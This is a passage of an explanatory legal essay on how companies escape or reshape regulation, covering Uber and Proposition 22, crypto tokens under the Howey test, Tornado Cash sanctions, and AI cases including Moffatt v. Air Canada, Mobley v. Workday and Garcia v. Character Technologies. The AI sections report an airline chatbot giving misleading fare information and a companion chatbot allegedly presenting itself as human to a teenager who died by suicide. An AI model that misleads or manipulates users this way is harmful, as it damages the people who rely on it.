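California's legislature had meanwhile made Uber's position there much more difficult by passing Assembly Bill 5 in 2019. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024), the law treated workers as employees unless the company could prove that they were free of its control, did work outside its usual business, and had an established trade or business in that kind of work. The law did not mention apps. The second condition made it important for Uber to be a technology company, because driving passengers is outside the usual business of a company that sells software. In October 2020 a state appeals court barred Uber and Lyft, its main American competitor, from misclassifying their drivers as contractors. The court had "little doubt" that lawmakers had expected the two companies to treat drivers as employees.

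By then the companies were asking voters to change the law. California voters can pass statutes directly, and Proposition 22 was on the November 2020 ballot. Uber gave about $58 million, DoorDash $52 million, Lyft $49 million, Instacart $32 million and Postmates $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California’s ballot measure battles* (2020). Opponents raised $20.3 million, according to Courthouse News, about a tenth of what the companies gave. The two sides' combined $224 million made it the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history. It passed with 58.6 percent of the vote.

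Proposition 22 makes app drivers independent contractors "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The company may not set their hours, require them to accept particular trips, or stop them from working elsewhere, though drivers may not take another app's jobs during a trip. In return, the company must provide minimum pay, accident insurance and, for drivers who qualify, money towards health insurance. Uber said guaranteed pay would be 120 percent of the minimum wage. Opponents said the benefits fell far short of what employees receive.

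The exemption applies only to a "network company", which has to maintain an "online-enabled application or platform" for on-demand rides or deliveries. A cab company that sends out its drivers by radio has to meet the three conditions of Assembly Bill 5, even if it gives them the same freedom.

Drivers and a labour union challenged Proposition 22, relying on a clause in California's constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power" over compensation for injured workers. A trial judge struck down all of the measure, but an appeals court reversed most of that decision, and in July 2024 the state's highest court unanimously upheld the rule that drivers are contractors. It reasoned that the clause does not stop voters from passing laws on the same subject. The court didn't need to decide whether Uber was a technology company, because Proposition 22 had already set the drivers' status.

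Changing the law in this way has advantages over the novelty argument. The new rule is public, and a majority of voters approved it. Some drivers value choosing their hours, and the measure protects that choice. But it is very hard to undo. Lawmakers can amend it only with a seven-eighths vote in each house and only in ways that further its purposes, and it states that changing the contractor rule does not further them. The Supreme Court of California left open whether the measure may limit the legislature's power over injury compensation in this way.

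### Changing the law as a business plan

Four years before the vote, Barry and Pollman had described this strategy, which they call "regulatory entrepreneurship". It means going into a business with a plan that relies heavily on getting the law changed. All companies lobby, but mostly to protect a business that is already legal. Uber entered cities where its service was of doubtful legality and expected the law to change. Tesla was in a similar position because it planned to sell directly to customers in states that required manufacturers to sell through dealers.

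The novelty argument is useful to ride-hailing and home-rental companies even if it is weak. Barry and Pollman point out that even when a rule's wording plainly covers a new business, the company can say that the officials who wrote the rule cannot have had that business in mind, since it did not exist. This creates legal uncertainty, and the company can grow while people argue about the rule. Barry and Pollman think the company's main concern is often not whether its reading is correct. Uber at times cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride, partly because a service with many customers is politically hard to ban. In Paris, it kept running a service after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines.

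Companies can also enlist their customers to oppose new rules. In 2015 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, proposed a rule that would have restricted Uber. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that always showed a 25-minute wait, and directed users to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. Airbnb spent $8.4 million to defeat a San Francisco measure against short-term rentals, with more than 2,000 volunteers knocking on doors.

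Barry and Pollman see some good in this. Taxi caps benefit a small group with a strong reason to defend them, while each passenger loses too little to campaign against them, and a company like Uber can organise the passengers. But the company will pursue whatever result is best for itself. Uber's customers had much more reason to want cheap, plentiful rides than to care about drivers' sick pay.

### Hiding from a law and imitating legal conduct

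Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, compares programmers to tax lawyers because both look for gaps between what a law is meant to achieve and what it can reach. His main example is file-sharing. Copyright owners had relied on suing the few companies able to distribute music on a large scale, so programmers designed networks that worked without a distributor. They also made sharing a song with strangers feel like copying a tape at home, which few people thought was wrong. Users could keep getting new music only because other people kept paying for it.

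Wu's *Strategic Law Avoidance Using the Internet* (2017), a response to Barry and Pollman, distinguishes evasion from avoidance. Evasion relies on concealment or geography, as when a business hides what it does or operates from somewhere the authorities cannot easily reach. Avoidance means arranging conduct so that the law does not directly apply. (In 2003 Wu had used "avoidance" more broadly, for ways of escaping a law without getting it changed.) The most successful companies, he writes, use mimicry, which makes regulated or illegal conduct look legal or unregulated. Uber fits this description well, because it operated openly but presented a taxi ride as a private deal between two people who had found each other through software.

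Wu thinks some avoidance is no better than tax evasion, because it escapes burdens that other people still carry. But he would tolerate some avoidance, because a law stays in force until somebody challenges it, even if technology has made it unnecessary or social norms have changed. A company with money at stake has a reason to challenge it.

He also thinks that officials should often enforce the old law vigorously, unless it is so obsolete that doing so would be ridiculous. Enforcement forces both sides to argue in public about whether the law's goals still matter. Without it, a company can win by being popular, without anyone having to explain why the rule was wrong.

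Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official involved, who had to work through the weekend to answer hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

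## Crypto-tokens and securities law

Just as Uber argued that it sold software and not transport, companies that sold crypto-tokens argued that they were selling software, or a kind of currency, and not investments. Anyone who sells an investment to the American public must normally give buyers detailed information about it, so the companies' legal duties depended on which description was right. They lost most of the early court cases, but from 2025 a new administration dropped many of the cases still in progress.

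### Tokens and disclosure

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, kept in identical copies on many computers. The computers follow the same software rules for adding entries, and these rules make old entries very hard to alter, so no bank has to maintain the record. A token is a unit of value in such a record. Bitcoin, the first large blockchain, mainly tracks its own coins. On Ethereum, a later blockchain whose coin is called ether, anyone can also store a "smart contract", a program that runs automatically when someone sends it money or instructions. Writing a smart contract that issues a new token takes little work. The issuer decides how many tokens there will be and what, if anything, they can be used for.

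A buyer can inspect a chair before buying it, but cannot tell from a share in a furniture company whether the company has any money or its managers are honest. After the crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 to deal with this problem. Unless an exemption applies, a company that offers a security to the public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish its finances, its plans, the names of its managers and the main risks.

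Congress expected sellers to invent new kinds of investments, so its definition of "security" includes the vaguer term "investment contract" as well as stocks and bonds. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief *SEC v. Edwards* cites an earlier ruling that Congress wanted the law to cover investments of every form, "by whatever name they are called".

### The orange groves

The meaning of "investment contract" comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey Company grew citrus fruit in Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half and sold the rest in narrow strips to raise money. Many buyers were guests at the company's nearby hotel, where staff pointed out the groves on tours and gave a sales talk to anyone interested. In a little over two years, 31 of the 42 buyers bought less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres,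 or about 64 trees.

Most buyers also signed a contract, usually for ten years, under which a sister company farmed the strip, pooled the fruit and paid the owner a share of the net profit. Owners could not enter the land to market their own oranges without the company's consent. The sales staff suggested a return of 10 percent a year.

The company said that it was selling land along with an optional farming service, and two lower courts agreed that this was an ordinary property sale. It was a familiarity argument, since anyone may sell land without registering with the SEC. The justices looked at the whole arrangement and found an investment contract, which has four parts:

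1. People invest money
2. in a common enterprise
3. expecting profits
4. that come from the efforts of others.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He pointed out that only 42 of 51 buyers had taken the farming contract, and thought the lower courts were entitled to see two separate deals. The majority thought offering the combination was enough. The test originally required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others, but later courts have asked whether other people do the essential managerial work.

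The *Howey* test is an open standard that isn't tied to any particular technique. The Supreme Court called it "a flexible rather than a static principle" that could adapt to whatever schemes people devised to get other people's money. Judges have since applied it to schemes involving chinchillas, beavers and warehoused whisky.

### The DAO

The first well-known attempt to run an investment fund as software was The DAO, which a German start-up called Slock.it created on Ethereum in 2016. Buyers sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens. Holders were to vote on which projects the fund would back and share in the earnings. The sale fits the *Howey* test quite closely:

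| Part of the test | Howey's groves | The DAO |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment of money** | A price per acre | About 12 million ether, worth some $150 million, for 1.15 billion tokens, or 13 cents each |
| **Common enterprise** | Pooled fruit and shared net profits | One pool of ether to pay for projects |
| **Expected profits** | 10 percent a year, according to the sales staff | A share of the projects' earnings |
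| **Efforts of others** | The sister company farmed the land | Slock.it built and promoted the fund, and curators it had chosen decided which projects could go to a vote |

The last row is the debatable one, because token holders could vote and Howey's buyers had no say over their trees. But someone who put in $1,000 held only 1/150,000 of the fund. The holders were scattered and mostly anonymous, and they could vote only on projects the curators had approved. The SEC concluded that the holders depended on Slock.it and the curators.

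The SEC (2017) found that the tokens were securities. It said that whether something is a security depends on the economic facts, "regardless of the terminology or technology used". It did not bring charges, but it used the report to warn others.

By then The DAO had failed. A hacker found a flaw in its code and took about $50 million before The DAO had funded anything, according to JD Supra's *Funds Talk* (2017). Most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers then agreed to change the software so that investors could get their ether back. This showed that people could still alter a record that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control.

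### Telegram and Ripple

In 2018 the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion by selling the right to receive 2.9 billion tokens, called Grams, once it had built a blockchain for them. It accepted that these contracts were securities, but said they were exempt from registration because it had sold them only to wealthy buyers. It argued that the Grams themselves would be a currency rather than securities by the time the public could buy them.

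In March 2020 Judge Kevin Castel in New York treated Telegram's contracts with early buyers and the buyers' later resales as one scheme. The buyers had paid about 38 cents per Gram in the first round and $1.33 in the second, well below the price Telegram expected at launch. They meant to resell to the public at a profit that depended on Telegram's work. Castel blocked the delivery of the Grams. In June Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to the buyers and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

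Ripple, a payments company, did better. Its founders had created 100 billion tokens called XRP and given 80 billion of them to the company, which sold them over several years. The SEC sued in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the same court as Castel, split the case according to how Ripple had sold the tokens:

- Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these were unregistered investment contracts, because the buyers knew that their money went to Ripple and expected it to raise the token's value.
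- Ripple had sold about $758 million on exchanges, where buyers and sellers are matched anonymously. Torres held that these were not investment contracts. Ripple's sales were less than 1 percent of XRP trading, so a buyer on an exchange had no idea whether the money went to Ripple or to a stranger.

The reasoning about exchanges leads to an odd result, because the law protected professional funds, which can ask their own questions, but not the amateurs who most needed disclosure. A buyer can also rely on Ripple's promises without knowing who sold the token. Two weeks after Torres's ruling, Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, declined to follow it in a case about Terraform, the company behind a failed dollar token. He noted that *Howey* does not distinguish between people who buy from the issuer and people who buy on a market.

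The Ripple case ended before an appeals court could settle the disagreement. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in 2024, and both sides appealed. The SEC, under new leadership, then asked her to cut the fine to $50 million as part of a settlement. She refused, and in August 2025 both sides dropped their appeals. The fine and the split ruling stand, but other judges don't have to follow the ruling.

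### How the SEC changed its mind

In 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for running an unregistered exchange in tokens that the SEC considered securities. Coinbase argued that a token bought on an exchange comes with no contract, so it cannot be an investment contract. In March 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case go ahead. She found that although crypto was new, the transactions fitted a framework for identifying securities that was nearly eighty years old.

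The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and later dropped its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance. It said it dropped the Coinbase case because it wanted to reform its approach to crypto, not because of any view of the merits. The industry had meanwhile sought political influence, much as Uber had, and a group funded largely by Coinbase, Ripple and a venture capital firm spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections.

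The companies had a fair complaint about the old approach. Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for tokens, and the SEC refused while continuing to sue. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal. A company could read *Howey* carefully and still not know whether its token was covered, which is a common problem with open standards. But few of the companies would have liked the rules the SEC would have written in 2022, and the old test was clear enough in plain cases such as Telegram's.

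### A network nobody controls

The industry's best argument is that Bitcoin has no issuer with information to disclose, which has little to do with tokens being new. Disclosure rules make sense when somebody knows things that buyers don't. Bitcoin has no company behind it, its software and transaction record are public, and no manager's plans decide its price. If the law required someone to register Bitcoin, nobody could fill in the form, because there would be no accounts or executives to describe. Buyers may still lose money, but not because an issuer withheld information.

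The argument that a token on a decentralized network is not a security is sound under *Howey* itself, because buyers are not relying on the efforts of others, which is the fourth part of the test. William Hinman, then a senior SEC official, accepted this argument in 2018. He said that buyers no longer rely on a central group once a network is "sufficiently decentralized", and that ether had reached that point. He left aside the fundraising that had paid for ether's creation.

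It is hard to decide which networks have reached that point. In March 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, tried to resolve this in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. The document describes a class of "digital commodities" that are not securities in themselves and names 16 examples, including Bitcoin, ether and XRP. A token qualifies if its value comes from the running of a "functional" network and from supply and demand, not from the essential managerial efforts of others.

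The agencies reason that a functional network has no central party, so nobody's managerial efforts can drive the price. But they define "functional" to mean only that people can use the token on its network, so a network that one company controls could qualify. They separately define a decentralized system as one that no person or group controls, and say only that a digital commodity "may be" part of one. The argument is strong for Bitcoin, but the agencies use it to support a category that could include tokens it doesn't fit.

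The rest of the interpretation is closer to *Howey*. The agencies compare a token to Howey's land, which was never a security even though the company sold it as part of one. A token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer induces people to buy with promises of managerial work that should bring them profits. It stops being subject to one when buyers can no longer reasonably expect that work because the issuer has either done it or clearly abandoned it.

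This helps explain why the agencies now list LBRY Credits, in a footnote, as a digital commodity, even though the SEC won a case in 2022 over how the company LBRY sold them. LBRY closed after the ruling. Under the new reading, the ruling and the classification can both be right.

The test also rewards the wrong behaviour in some cases. An issuer that publishes milestones, staff and sources of funding probably creates an investment contract, while one whose promises have "no semblance of an actionable business plan" probably does not, even though its buyers need disclosure at least as much. Under the agencies' approach, an issuer that abandons its project may still be liable for misleading people at the time of sale, and the antifraud rules are separate from the question of what promises create a contract.

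The law firm Davis Polk expects the test to be hard to apply to the roughly 10,000 tokens that already exist. Someone must collect everything an issuer said to buyers, decide which statements counted as promises, and work out whether the issuer has kept or abandoned each one.

### Code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money comes from, raised a different problem. Many people deposit the same fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and each can later withdraw that amount to a new address by supplying a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Some users wanted privacy for lawful payments, while others were thieves, including hackers working for North Korea. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, which have run unaltered since.

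In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019. It acted under a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Six users sued, and Coinbase paid for the case.

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled for the users in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it, which nobody can do with a program that anyone may use and no one can alter. Even the sanctions had not stopped North Korea from using it. The judges also rejected the Treasury's fallback claims that the code was a contract or a service, since there was no other party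 to agree with and nobody doing any work. They recognised that the ruling left a gap in the law and said Congress should close it.

The ruling is hard to fault as a reading of "property". Property had worked well enough as a proxy for bank accounts and ships, which always have an owner who is hurt when they are blocked. The ruling did not cover smart contracts that their developers could still change. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues".

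The gap covered the code but did not protect its developers from prosecution. Prosecutors had charged Roman Storm, a developer, with conspiring to launder money, to break sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers said that he had written software and never held anyone's money. Prosecutors pointed out that the developers still ran parts of the service, such as the website most people used to reach the contracts, and made money from it. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two. A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering.

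A person could be liable under a rule about conduct even when a rule about property did not cover the code. It is less clear whether the conduct rule should have applied to Storm. Treasury guidance from 2019 had distinguished people who run a mixing service from people who only supply the software, and Storm had some reason to think he was in the second group. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that the department would not bring new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose makers did not control users' money.

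### What the new rules keep and drop

Congress has passed one major crypto law, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It covers payment stablecoins, tokens that keep a fixed value, usually a dollar, and that the issuer must buy back at that value. Under the act, payment stablecoins from approved issuers are not securities, but issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury bills or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. They must also publish what they hold each month and put token holders first if they go bankrupt. They may not pay holders interest simply for holding the token. These rules probably protect people better than a prospectus would for a token meant to work like cash.

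The wider market structure bill, the Clarity Act, has not become law. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, it would divide tokens between the SEC and the CFTC, and a network certified as a "mature blockchain system" would move from the SEC to the CFTC. It would also require exchanges to keep customers' assets separate and would exempt some decentralised finance. The House passed it in July 2025. On 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to end debate on whether to take it up failed 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Most of the opposition came from Democrats, joined by a few Republicans, as CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reported. Senator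 Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was still pressing for it in November.

Without the bill, the SEC is doing what it can with its existing powers. In August 2026 it proposed a set of rules, summarised in its fact sheet *Regulation Crypto Assets*. A start-up could raise up to $5 million over four years by selling tokens, with a short written description in place of registration. It would not have to provide any financial statements (Dudek, Fallon and colleagues, 2026, *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings*). Larger issuers could raise up to $75 million a year, with audited accounts required above $20 million. Once an issuer had finished or permanently stopped its promised work, it could certify this publicly, and securities law would no longer apply to the token. The SEC could challenge a false certificate.

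| | Kept | Replaced | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GENIUS Act** (passed) | The issuer's duty to buy tokens back | SEC registration, where it might have applied, by reserves and monthly reports | Securities-law claims over approved stablecoins |
| **March 2026 interpretation** (in force) | *Howey*, and registration or an exemption for sales that come with promises of managerial work | The SEC's case-by-case lawsuits, by published categories | Securities rules for trading in tokens whose issuers have finished or given up |
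| **Regulation Crypto Assets** (proposed) | Federal rules against fraud and manipulation; the states' power to prosecute fraud | Full registration, by shorter disclosures | Accounts for the smallest issuers; state registration of offerings |

The proposal would also keep the usual registration rules for brokers and exchanges that handle tokens still under an investment contract, according to a separate note by Davis Polk. The loss of state review matters most for small offerings, because state officials are often the only regulators with time to look at them.

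*US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that in late November Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the SEC to withdraw two crypto measures, warning that they would weaken investor protection and create loopholes. Meanwhile, the SEC plans to go further. CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants formal rules for ordinary securities issued as tokens, in addition to an exemption from September. The industry still wants the Clarity Act, partly because a later commission could withdraw the March interpretation much more easily than Congress could repeal a statute.

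### How much the gap cost investors

Uncertainty over securities law explains only some of the money people have lost in crypto. The FBI's 2024 internet crime report lists $9.3 billion in reported losses involving cryptocurrency, about $5.8 billion of it from investment fraud. The true figure is probably higher, since many victims never complain. In a typical case, a stranger befriends someone online and persuades them to send money to a fake trading site. That is a crime however *Howey* is read, and the people who run such sites would not have registered with the SEC even if its rules had been clear.

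When the exchange FTX failed in 2022, its customers lost about $8 billion, according to the judge who sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried had secretly spent customers' deposits. Clearer rules might have helped, because ordinary brokers must keep customers' assets separate from their own, and regulators check that they do. But FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and did not officially accept American customers on it, so American rules might not have applied.

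Terraform's collapse in 2022 is a better example of a case where disclosure rules might have helped buyers. Prosecutors put the losses at more than $40 billion. The company had told buyers that its software kept its main token worth a dollar. When the price slipped in May 2021 and then recovered, Terraform credited the software, although a trading firm had quietly bought the token to prop up its price. A registered company would have had to disclose that arrangement, though one willing to lie to its buyers might also have lied to the SEC.

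## Chatbots and hiring software in court

Crypto companies argued about what they were selling, while companies that make or use AI have more often argued about who acted. Many legal rules apply to whoever made a statement or a decision, and some also depend on what that person knew or intended. When a program produces the statement or screens out the job applicant, the company can say that it did not act itself. Courts have dealt with this argument fairly easily when a rule depends only on whether a company was careless or whom its conduct harmed, but rules that require intent are harder to apply.

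### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved families. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but the answer linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

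Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase of an argument that Air Canada never explained, though people often quote it as the airline's own claim. The argument would be just as odd if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

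Rivers applied the existing law of negligent misrepresentation without extending it. A claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a loss, and he found all five. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to know that one part of its website was less reliable than another. Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference between the two fares, $650.88, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

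The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's blog described the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It may be an even smaller step, because the chatbot may only have picked from answers written in advance. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the type of software, and it is hard to see why a more advanced chatbot would give the airline a better excuse.

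### The company that sells the hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday. All of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged Black, older and disabled applicants.

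Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that its customers did the hiring. The federal discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, but they define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday was an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and passing others on, which employers traditionally do themselves. Lin thought it made no difference whether AI did this or a person in an office reading résumés. She warned that treating software differently could "gut" the discrimination laws.

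This reading does not make the maker of a spreadsheet an employer's agent when a manager uses it to sort applicants, because the manager still decides whom to drop. Workday's liability therefore depends on how much of the decision its software makes. The company says its customers stay in control.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday intended to discriminate. His disparate impact claim survived. Under disparate impact law, a hiring practice can be illegal even without discriminatory intent if it disproportionately screens out a protected group and has no adequate justification.

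Software could have this effect long before modern AI. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes a British medical school that wrote a program in the 1980s to sort applications, modelled on its past admissions. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. He also identifies a gap in the law. Most discrimination statutes protect a list of characteristics, such as skin colour. If a program created a new category of people unrelated to any characteristic on the list, it could reject them all without breaking such a statute, however unfair that was.

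In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of everyone aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and had not been recommended by it. Each person has to opt in. Workday objected that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. It had told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. In July she added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought the year before.

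None of these rulings decided whether the software treats older applicants worse. One of Mobley's biggest legal problems is unrelated to AI. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law's ban on disparate impact protects existing employees but not outside applicants, though their rulings do not bind Lin.

### The 2023 statement and what became of it

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal job discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024, in line with federal policy at the time. In April 2023 the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division had issued a joint statement saying that their existing legal powers applied to automated systems just as they did to other practices. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said there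 was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Five cabinet departments joined an expanded version of the statement a year later.

The statement created no law, and the policy behind it ended after the change of president. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and in September the EEOC moved to close the complaints that relied on that theory alone. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

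Trump's order left the statutes in place, so people like Mobley can still sue. But federal agencies have mostly stopped using disparate impact, the theory that suits hiring software best because it doesn't require proof of intent. Private lawsuits are a weak substitute for agency enforcement because an agency can demand the records, while a rejected applicant rarely knows that a program was involved, let alone how it treated everyone else.

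The FTC was still scrutinizing chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children who used them.

### Section 230 and text that a program writes

When words online cause harm, American companies may have a defence that Air Canada did not have, under Section 230 of the Communications Act. This is the 1934 law that also contained the ban on intercepting and divulging telephone calls. Congress added Section 230 in 1996, largely because of a ruling about an online bulletin board.

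In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service that removed offensive posts, that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy, and in 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy was a publisher, much like a newspaper, because it screened what its users wrote. Four years earlier, a federal court had ruled for CompuServe, a competitor that did not review posts. Together, the rulings left a company that screened posts at greater legal risk than one that did not.

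Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The service can remove material in good faith without losing this protection. Whoever wrote a post is still liable for it. The law defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

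AI companies can make a reasonable case that chatbots are covered. A model learns from text other people wrote, and it produces nothing until a user asks. Courts have protected search engines that show extracts from other people's pages. Under this familiarity argument, a chatbot is another way of passing on what others have said. The argument is strongest when a chatbot accurately repeats a page it has just retrieved.

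The Section 230 defense is much weaker when a model composes a new sentence. The user supplied only the question, and often no one had made the claim in the answer before, which leaves no "other" provider. The company that built and runs the model is at least partly responsible for creating the sentence, and the law's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in part". Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar in 2023, when the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations. Cox and Wyden have also said that their law was not meant for generative AI, although courts give little weight to what legislators say decades later.

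Companies have been slow to test the Section 230 defence, and OpenAI did not rely on it in the defamation case described below. A company that uses the defence has to say that the words came from someone else, which is awkward if it also wants to claim them as protected speech.

### Character.AI and the right to hear a chatbot

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had first worked on the technology at Google, which had since rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal.

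The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Her May 2025 order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), addresses two arguments that would have ended most or all of the case.

The defendants' broader argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all the claims because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. They compared its characters with those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected. So the company was saying that its product was nothing new, and the novelty argument came from Garcia's lawyers. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they called the output "probabilistic computations" and said that a right to listen requires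 a human speaker.

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots). She reasoned that the chatbot's resemblance to a game was not enough, because the Supreme Court protected games on the ground that they communicate ideas. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company that leaves a choice to an AI has made any expressive choice itself. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at this stage of the case.

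The law professor Eric Goldman found this plainly wrong. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who the speaker is. He suggests that the defendants avoided that question because claiming the words as their own would have made it harder to deny being the publisher if someone sued them for defamation.

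The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on new media can become "defaults" for decades. Precedent supports FIRE, because courts have repeatedly rejected suits that blamed books, films and games for deaths, including one by a mother whose son had played *Dungeons & Dragons*. But every player of that game could buy the same rulebook, whereas Character.AI generated its replies for an individual boy, and nobody at the company chose what to tell him. Users do receive ideas from a chatbot, so a court may well eventually decide that they have some right to its output, but the comparison with a book doesn't show how strong that right should be.

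The defendants' narrower argument was that Character.AI was a service. Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless, but it applies only to products. The standard legal text that Florida follows doesn't define "product" but gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. Conway followed a Florida ruling that the Lyft app was a product because the complaint concerned its design and not any idea expressed in it. The plaintiff in that case had blamed the app for distracting the driver who hit him.

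She therefore let Garcia's product claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design. Garcia had alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters seem human, for example by having them stutter and write "Uhm".

Goldman calls the line between design and content illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He is right about some of the features, such as a character's insistence that it is a real person, which is both a design choice and content. But a missing age check is much easier to separate from what the chatbot writes. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment stops the government from requiring age checks online, but that argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

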